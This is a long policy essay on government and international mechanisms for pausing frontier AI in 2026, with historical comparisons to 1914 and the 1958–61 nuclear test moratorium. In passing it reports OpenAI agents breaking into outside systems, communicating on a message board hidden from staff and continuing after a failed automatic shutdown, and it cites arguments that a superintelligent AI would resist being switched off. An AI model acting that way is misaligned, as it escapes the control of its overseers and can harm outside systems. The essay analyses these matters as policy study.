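The AI companies had not agreed on a stopping point by December 2026, but the American government had already made one of them withdraw its best models in a single evening. On Friday, 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, and most customers did not regain access until 1 July.

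### The order of 12 June

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

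The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute that evening. The replies stopped at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Other users may have lost access a little earlier or later.

The order restricted who could use two finished models but did not stop any training. Anthropic could go on selling its older models and building new ones. Export controls could still have slowed training indirectly. A company might need licenses for foreign employees who develop or maintain its AI systems if the order is read broadly, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Two weeks later, the Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos.

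The government gave no details of its concern in the letter. Anthropic learned that officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. Fable and Mythos use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anyone who could fully break Fable's safeguards would have Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

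The Amazon researchers had not gone that far. They had got Fable to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has not published any evidence against it. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

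### One signature and a doubtful legal basis

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department had never sent one that barred every foreign national from using a product.

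Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown doubts that these powers extend that far. The department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

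An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Anthropic had already complied, while saying publicly that it disagreed. A government may therefore need only a plausible legal claim to stop a model quickly, since a company is unlikely to defy a national security order while the courts decide. The company might resist harder if the order stopped its research for months.

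Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Members of both parties questioned the bureau's approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

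This arrangement is fast, but it provides little protection against mistakes. In Berlin in 1914, the Kaiser could halt a division without consulting anyone, and he had no independent advice on whether he should. Lutnick could at least draw on the department's AI testing center, though the public cannot tell how closely he followed its findings.

### How the models came back

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let a group of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos, and on 30 June it removed the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

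Lutnick set out the terms in a letter seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Anthropic separately promised the government early access to important new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research.

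When the halt began, no one had written down a condition for lifting it. Anthropic and the government worked one out over two and a half weeks, while customers who depended on Fable used something else. If the government had published a threshold first, Anthropic might have fixed the weakness before release or challenged the threshold before it applied.

### A voluntary system with an implied penalty

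Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out this kind of control. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, would decide which models were capable enough to be covered. Trump specified that this part of the executive order did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

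OpenAI soon complied without receiving such a letter. It had planned a general release of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. It received approval for a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. Kessler's testimony supports this. Asked what would make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

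The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, often criticizes Trump, but it accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It also worries about favoritism, since the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a Defense Department decision to label the company a supply chain risk.

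The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered. Officials may have good reasons to keep some cybersecurity tests secret. But a company that does not know the threshold cannot plan to halt at it, and a foreign rival cannot tell whether the United States is restraining its own developers.

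### The NSA and the code-breaking research

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team in close contact with the NSA, according to the summary in Ghosts in the Machine.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that the discussions had begun in the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Some intelligence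 officials feared that China might steal the results.

The NSA disputed these reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). Both accounts could be partly true, because pausing one line of research would hardly slow the companies' development of new models. VandeHei's claim that the agency sometimes slows unreleased models is harder to reconcile with the denial. His sources are anonymous, but the agency has reasons not to discuss such work.

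If the request was made as reported, the government was trying to stop research before it produced something dangerous, whereas in June it had withdrawn a finished product. A halt to research is much harder to define, because a company can close its cryptography project and still train models that get better at mathematics in general, and a later model might find the same weaknesses if asked.

Such a pause is also hard to make effective if only some developers join it. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet, though these posed no immediate threat. If two companies could reach such results separately, a third might too. The pause could still give banks and websites time to move to newer encryption, which the companies said the discoveries did not affect.

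### The White House accord

On 29 September, two days before OpenAI resumed the training it had paused that month, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

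- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

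These layers could have helped OpenAI. A team checking its controls might have found the fault in the automatic shutdown before it failed on 20 September. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. Such warnings would have been harder to ignore if they had gone directly to a board committee.

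But the accord names nobody who can stop a model. An auditor who finds a serious weakness can report it, and the board committee must see that the company fixes it, but the company may keep training while it does so. The accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulation. It mentions the possibility of later laws but commits nobody to them. Trump called the accord "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei considered it only "a start," while David Sacks, the president's adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

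### Proposals for an emergency shutdown

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had already introduced a bill in July that would give an official that power. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order a company to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

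California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published a broader plan on 18 November, the same week that the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state would set safety standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and it could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) adds that companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. They would still have 24 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk.

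Even 24 hours could be too long. In September an OpenAI employee ended the dangerous run after about two and a half hours. State officials could do little in an emergency like that, but they could prevent a company from restarting too soon. Newsom's advisers describe the shutdown power as several layers of intervention rather than a single switch, and layers would suit this purpose better.

*California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 26 November that Newsom, whose term ends in early January, wanted action on the bills within a month. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in California, but it is less clear how far the state's authority would extend to training runs in other states.

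| Measure (2026) | Status | Who could order a halt | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control letter, 12 June | Used once, then lifted | Commerce secretary | Foreign access to finished models |
| Executive order, 2 June | In force | Nobody | Nothing; early access is voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Introduced in Congress | Homeland security secretary | Systems that could cause catastrophe |
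| White House accord, 29 September | Signed, voluntary | Nobody named | Nothing directly |
| California plan, 18 November | Proposed | The state | Dangerous models and self-improvement beyond a cap |

Amodei himself wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as public releases. In the passage of his November essay that Lifland quotes, he asks for a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." Lifland supports the power but still expects disputes, because nobody can yet measure these risks well. The June order is an example of Lifland's point, since Anthropic and the government disagreed about the same short demonstration.

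### What the United States and China agreed

An American official can stop American companies but not Chinese ones. After Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue*.

The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that no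 written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

An unwritten agreement is easy to reach because nobody has to define its terms. A person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds might count as "involved" to one government but not the other. None of these understandings commits either country to stop or slow a training run.

The incident channel could be more useful. If a Chinese model attacked American computers during a test, Beijing could quickly explain that it was an accident, but this would help only if Washington believed it. In July 1914 the Tsar tried to reassure the Kaiser by telegram and instead convinced him that Russia had already spent days preparing for war.

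### How one country could check that another had stopped

MIRI published two papers in 2025 on what a verified halt would involve. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists the capabilities governments would need to build beforehand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

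Both plans start by tracking chips. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data center. Under the draft treaty, any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a chip introduced in 2022, would have to be in a registered and monitored facility. Governments would also need to find chips that companies bought before the register existed, including smuggled ones.

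The treaty would then limit what anyone could do with the registered chips. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Developers would have to declare runs above 10^22 and accept monitoring. The 10^24 limit is a hundredth of the threshold at which California's law counts a model as a frontier model. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, needed about a third of the 10^24 operations the treaty would allow.

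The cluster limit is so low because a fairly small hidden cluster could break the training limit. Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours |

Inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips, because it needs an enormous building, cooling equipment and about as much electricity as a city. A thousand chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse and use perhaps 1.4 megawatts, no more than a modest factory, so inspectors probably couldn't find them by satellite. They would have a better chance with a chip register, if it showed that a thousand chips were missing.

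Inspectors at a registered site would have to distinguish training a model from serving customers, which can use the same machines. They could examine logs of the computing work, rerun samples of it to see whether the results matched, or restrict the connections between groups of chips to make a large training run impractical. The inspected country would worry about its trade and military secrets, so the inspectors would need methods that revealed as little as possible about the models.

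Whistleblowers could expose secret projects that machines and satellites miss. Suppose a project needs 50 people, and each has a 3 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 78 percent. With only ten people, it is 26 percent. A country that imprisons informants might cut each person's chance to 0.3 percent, which would lower the chance of exposure for a 50-person project to 14 percent. MIRI's draft includes protection for whistleblowers, but China and the United States would not necessarily offer the same protection in practice.

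Better methods would gradually weaken any limit on computing. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, then after four years a run of 10^24 operations would do what takes 8 × 10^25 today. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban is the hardest part to enforce, since a few people can do some of this research with a whiteboard and a small number of chips.

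MIRI thought in 2025 that its proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that progress in AI could make it less effective. Kaplan's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations supports that concern. MIRI also acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will to sign such a treaty, and they still do not have it after the two summits of 2026.

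### Pause first, or keep the lead?

MIRI's draft is one of the deals that Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pursue after it pauses its own research. Amodei wants a slowdown that fits within America's lead.

Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland expects the work to take many years, which would be longer than any plausible US lead over China. He reads Amodei as believing that the right choices at home could make the risks very small. If Amodei is right, the United States might solve most of the problem before China caught up, and a pause could waste part of that lead.

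They also differ on whether China would respond to a pause. As a signal, a pause would certainly involve more sacrifice than a statement after a summit. But the Tsar's halt of 29 July 1914 also involved sacrifice, and the Germans did not notice it. The Chinese government would need a way to confirm an American pause, and even then it might use the time to catch up.

Lifland's plan allows for this. If China refused a deal, American developers would resume and the United States would try to slow China down, but the pause would already have used up part of the lead. The two months between the September and November summits equal a sixth to a third of Amodei's estimate of the lead, and those talks produced no limit on training. Negotiating chip registers and inspections would probably take much longer.

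The American government also lacks a tested legal power to order such a pause. The June letter stopped foreigners from using two models, and even that stretched the law. Lifland's plan would probably need new legislation, or companies willing to stop at the government's request, before any talks with China could begin.

Governments could start building the register and training inspectors while research continued, without giving up any of the lead. An American pause would then be easier for China to confirm and might not have to last as long. Amodei would also have reason to want these preparations, because his approach offers no protection once China has caught up.

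## Where the comparison with 1914 holds and where it fails

By December 2026, governments had not built the chip registers that a verified halt would need, so people who argue about stopping AI still reason largely from past cases. The table compares nine of them on five points: whether the activity could physically stop, who could order a stop, whether there was another plan, what the side that stopped would lose to rivals, and whether rivals could see the stop.

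| Case | Physically possible? | Who could order it | Other plan | Loss to rivals | Visible to rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1 August 1914 | Waiting, yes; turning the whole army east, probably not | The Kaiser, relying on Moltke for the facts | None since 1913 | Surprise at Liège, time to beat France | No |
| Russia, 29 July 1914 | Yes, by telephone | The Tsar, against his generals' advice | An improvised partial mobilization | Days, for an army already slower than Germany's | No |
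| Austria-Hungary's Second Army, 1914 | Yes at first; his railway staff advised against it on 31 July | Conrad | Two, with no way to switch between them | Troops for the attack on Serbia | Unclear |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia, 1913 | Yes | The two monarchs | Return to peacetime strength | Little, since both stood down | Yes, by agreement |
| India, 2002 | Yes | Vajpayee and his cabinet | Wait at the border | More each month | Troops, yes; intentions, no |
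| Manhattan Project, 1944–45 | Yes | The president | A new target, Japan | Nothing to Germany, which had given up | No |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes, within five hours | The commerce secretary | Older models stayed on sale | Sales, but no training | Yes |
| OpenAI, July–October 2026 | Yes, though an automatic shutdown failed | Executives, and staff on duty | Smaller runs, safety work | Three weeks or so at most | Partly; it hid one restart for 22 days |
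| Anthropic, November 2026 | Yes, before the run began | Amodei | Safety work | About six weeks at most, if the run starts in January | Only once announced |

Some kind of stop was physically possible in every case. Austria-Hungary and Russia could risk standing down in 1913 because they did it together, and India could risk waiting because its plan did not depend on an early attack. Waiting was dangerous for Germany because its plan did depend on one.

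The AI companies gave up little when they halted. No company has yet had to stop for months with a rival close behind, which is the situation most like July 1914. The events of 2026 therefore provide little evidence about this hardest case, where the comparison with 1914, if sound, is most useful.

### Where the two are alike

The closest likeness between 1914 and the AI race is the fear of falling behind. Moltke expected Russia to be too strong by 1917, and American officials talk about AI in similar terms. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes President Trump's call, in the foreword to an AI policy, for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." A Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 mentions "the AI arms race" in a sentence about replacing system components. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh,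 2026) notes that the memorandum takes the race for granted.

The German General Staff could count Russian divisions and miles of railway track, but Singh argues that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, so the figures come from people who profit from them. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a lead in AI would cover, how long it would last, and why models should matter so much more than factories, energy and alliances. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

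In the late 1950s the United States rushed to build long-range missiles because American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead. But in 1961 American intelligence could find only four such Soviet missiles. The same mistake would be easier to make with AI, because a rival's AI capability is harder to measure than its number of missiles.

The comparison with 1914 is weaker on the point of having only one plan. OpenAI and Anthropic both found other work for their chips or staff during their halts, whereas Moltke had no other plan for seven armies. But these halts lasted weeks, and neither company has shown that it has a plan for a halt lasting a year.

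Leaders in both periods depended on experts who said that stopping was impossible. Moltke told the Kaiser that the army could not be turned east, but he also did not want to turn it. Amodei openly calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable. His claim that it is infeasible is about what other countries would do, though, and a government can also ask its own diplomats and intelligence services about that. On technical questions, officials rely much more on the companies, which told them how fast the code-breaking research was moving. Outside evaluators, which the Kaiser lacked, could reduce this dependence.

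The Russian generals argued that a partial mobilization would be worse than none because it would wreck the full one. People make a similar argument about partial AI pauses, but they worry that the work will move somewhere less safe, either to a more careless company or, as Kaplan fears, from pretraining to heavier reinforcement learning. Stopping one training run does not disrupt the next in the way the generals feared. Neither argument has had a proper test, since the Russian partial mobilization lasted only 18 hours and no government has yet capped pretraining.

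Thresholds also shifted in both periods, and the people bound by them could change or ignore them. In July 1914 the Russian government began its "period preparatory to war" although its own rules required it to wait until war was inevitable. Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their safety frameworks around the time the old wording would have applied. Their changes made it easier not to stop, which is much the same as making it easier to go forward, as Russia did.

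### What makes an AI program easier to halt

Engineers can save a half-trained model and resume training later, whereas an army that halts partway through deployment has men and guns in the wrong places and an enemy who may attack. This is probably the most important difference in AI's favor, but a company that can resume within hours gives its rivals little reason to trust its pause.

AI programs also leave more time to decide. Schlieffen allowed about forty days to defeat France, so a week's delay would have used up more than a sixth of Germany's time. A company with a three-month lead loses about a thirteenth of that lead in a week. An AI program can also slow down, whereas a general who mobilized at half speed would mostly have helped the enemy. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing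 research.

But accidents during training unfold much faster than the program as a whole moves. In September, OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the run continued for more than two hours. If AI speeds up AI research, the leads will shrink as well. Gavin observes that railways shortened the time for decisions in 1914 while political institutions did not change. Europe had no United Nations where rivals could talk, and little within its governments made soldiers and civilians share their plans. The United States and China now have a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, which is more than the Kaiser and the Tsar had, though neither arrangement has faced a crisis.

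A company can finish a training run and keep the model to itself, much as Moltke proposed to deploy the army and wait. This is safer for a company than it was for Germany, because the German plan scheduled an attack on Liège, in neutral Belgium, while a training run only produces a model. Keeping the model is still risky, because someone might steal it, or it might break out during testing, as OpenAI's agents did. The company's own researchers may also start using it to build the next one.

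Companies answer to the law, while no court or ministry had authority over the governments of 1914. Anthropic obeyed the commerce secretary within five hours although it disagreed with him. But the law helps only when a government wants a halt. No one has authority over the United States and China either, so a race between them resembles 1914 more than a race between two American companies does.

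### What makes it harder

Gavin thinks the biggest difference between railways and cyber weapons lies in mobilization. Anyone could see a country's railways, compare them with a neighbor's and watch the trains carry soldiers to the border. With cyber weapons, it is much less clear who is mobilizing, how or why. The same is true of training runs. A satellite photograph of a data center doesn't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

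Gavin overstates how well rivals understood one another in 1914. They could see troops move but often misread the purpose, and Germany did not notice the Tsar's halt of 29 July. Restraint was therefore already hard to see then, and with AI the activity itself is also hard to see.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI often work identically, so inspectors would need to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel that would require military AI to carry watermarks or run on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep their access to markets. This could help outsiders recognize a military system, but they still would not know whether a company had stopped training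 a civilian one.

Armies and AI programs also differ in whether they can earn money. India's mobilization was expensive and earned nothing, so the government had a good reason to bring the soldiers home. A frontier AI program produces models that its owner can sell. An idle army keeps costing its government money until it is demobilized, whereas a company that halts its program loses more revenue the longer it waits.

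A mobilization also ends when the trains reach the border. AI companies start work on the next model as soon as they finish the last, or sooner, so a company that wants to stay below a threshold must decide to do so repeatedly, and will cross it if its leaders give in even once.

Finally, a train cannot act to keep itself running. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent AI would have a strong incentive to prevent people from switching it off, because being switched off would thwart almost any goal it had. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it on. They conclude that people could stop it only before it became superintelligent. This is a prediction about systems that do not exist yet, but OpenAI's agents had already used a message board that the staff did not know about, so it would be unwise to assume that a model will do nothing while people decide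 whether to stop it.

These differences mostly make a short halt easier and a long one harder. A company that stops for a few weeks loses little and keeps everything it has built. After a year it would have lost a great deal of money and perhaps its lead, and it still could not be sure that its rivals had stopped.

### How writers have used 1914

Most writers who apply 1914 to AI use it more loosely. The blogger robertsdavidn likens mobilization to a software program. In his account, the plans controlled the generals who had written them, and nobody could stop a mobilization after it began. He fears that people could lose control of AI in the same way. The Tsar's telephone call shows that this popular version of the story is too simple. Country Squire's *A Response to Henry Kissinger Part II* (2023) also uses Europe's dependence on trains as a basic analogy for the dangers of AI.

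Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, compared relations between the United States and China to the years before the First World War, with AI as a possible new means of destroying humanity, according to Bove (2023). His comparison concerns the rivalry between the powers, not their mobilization by rail. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) also concerns rivalry, using the race to build dreadnought battleships as its example.

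*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) studies 1914 by having language models play the governments. In simulations that began with a naval incident between Britain and Germany, the countries prepared for war but did not fight. In another set, Austria-Hungary, Germany and Russia mobilized at once every time. Some of those runs ended in a general war, but in one every country mobilized and none fought. The paper nevertheless concludes that a major war was bound to come eventually. That is hard to accept, because the models had probably been trained on many accounts of the real war, and a handful of simulations cannot show that anything was inevitable.

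Kramer and Muttreja (2022), in *International relations*, report that the political scientist Joseph Nye wants Americans to remember how Europe sleepwalked into war when they think about China. An article in E-International Relations argues that comparisons with the Anglo-German rivalry overlook nuclear deterrence and Russia's part in driving Germany toward war. China faces no realistic threat of invasion, so it has less reason to act as Germany did. This is a strong objection to predicting a war, but it has less bearing on whether a company or country would halt an AI program, because a government that feels safe from invasion can still refuse to come second in AI.

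### Judging the method

Gavin calls the comparison between railways and cyber weapons "at best, an imperfect fit," and he warns against studying a technology while ignoring the political quarrels behind a war. He still thinks it is worth drawing such analogies carefully, since policymakers will use analogies anyway.

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong has studied what happens when leaders reason from historical analogies. When President Lyndon Johnson was deciding whether to send a large force to Vietnam, he wrote in a note to himself, "To give in = another Munich." Khong (2021), in *Beware of Munich*, explains that a leader uses such an analogy to judge what kind of problem he faces, how much is at stake, what he should do and whether it will work. Because the analogy draws his attention to similarities between the two situations, he may miss crucial differences. The Munich analogy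 also depends on a guess that a firmer Britain would have stopped Hitler in 1938.

The popular account of 1914 also relies on a guess that Europe would have stayed at peace if its mobilization timetables had been more flexible. Most historians doubt this. A leader who believes it will treat an AI halt mainly as an engineering problem and may overlook people who do not want to stop. A leader who thinks of Munich instead might reject any pause as a concession to China, though neither analogy shows whether China would match one.

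No analogy fits completely. USIP's *The Perils of a Cold War Analogy for Today’s U.S.-China Rivalry* quotes the historian David Hackett Fischer, who called a "perfect analogy" a contradiction in terms. Comparing several cases partly corrects for this. *What is Escalation?* (2024) cites the crises before the First World War as evidence that the same move, such as massing troops on a border, can precede calm in one crisis and trouble in the next. Someone who knew only about 1914, when mobilization led to war, or only about 1913, when the troops went home, would expect other mobilizations to end the same way.

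### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The nuclear test moratorium resembles a joint AI pause more closely than anything that happened in 1914 does. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended weapons development rather than an attack, and each feared the others would use the time to get ahead.

The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it was halting its nuclear tests, just after completing a large series. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect cheating. On 22 August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that all three countries fitted in last-minute tests before talks opened on 31 October. AI companies that knew the date of a pause would have the same reason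 to hurry work through before it began.

The halt lasted much longer than a year. In 1959 the Soviet Union promised not to resume testing until another country did, as Time reported when the Western powers extended their suspension. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, but the three still did not test. The moratorium ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began testing again during a crisis over Berlin.

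Rivals had kept a pause for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors, partly because large explosions are hard to hide. The Geneva experts thought that 170 monitoring posts could detect nine in ten underground tests down to five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. If each test had an independent one-in-ten chance of escaping notice, a country would have had one chance in a thousand of hiding all three of three tests. AI has no comparable detector, and a single hidden training run could matter far more than one hidden test.

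The moratorium ended with a rush of tests. The three powers had held 231 tests in the atmosphere from 1953 to 1958, or fewer than 40 a year. The two superpowers then held more than 200 tests in the last four months of 1961 and in 1962, a rate of at least 150 a year. The counts do not cover exactly the same kinds of test, but the increase is too large for that to explain it. The weapons laboratories and the military had pressed throughout the moratorium to resume testing. An AI pause that stopped training but let research continue could end in the same way, with each company starting the training runs it had postponed.

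The talks failed over inspections. The United States wanted 20 a year, then 8 to 10, and President John F. Kennedy would have considered five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three. He later wrote that inspectors would have found his country "in a relatively weak position." JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the Soviets had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons they could deliver. A country or company may therefore refuse inspection to hide that it is behind, even if it does not plan to cheat.

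The Soviet Union later stopped nuclear testing on its own in August 1985. The United States kept testing, and the Soviets gave that as their reason for ending the halt in February 1987, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. The halt lasted a year and a half, which suggests that a large state can sustain a long pause without a partner, at least when it already has thousands of nuclear weapons.

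Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, warns that nuclear analogies already dominate the debate about AI and can mislead. She points out that the harm from an AI model often comes after a company releases it, when other people misuse it, and that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of such a release. Governments also owned the bombs and made no money from testing them. For these reasons, a test moratorium was probably easier to keep than an AI pause would be. The moratorium is a better guide than 1914 to how rivals behave during a long pause, while 1914 is more useful for understanding the hours in which a leader tries to order one.

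In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for banning the nuclear tests they could monitor, those in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The ban reduced people's exposure to fallout, but testing moved underground and became routine. Companies could likewise respond to a limit on very large training runs by turning to methods it did not cover.
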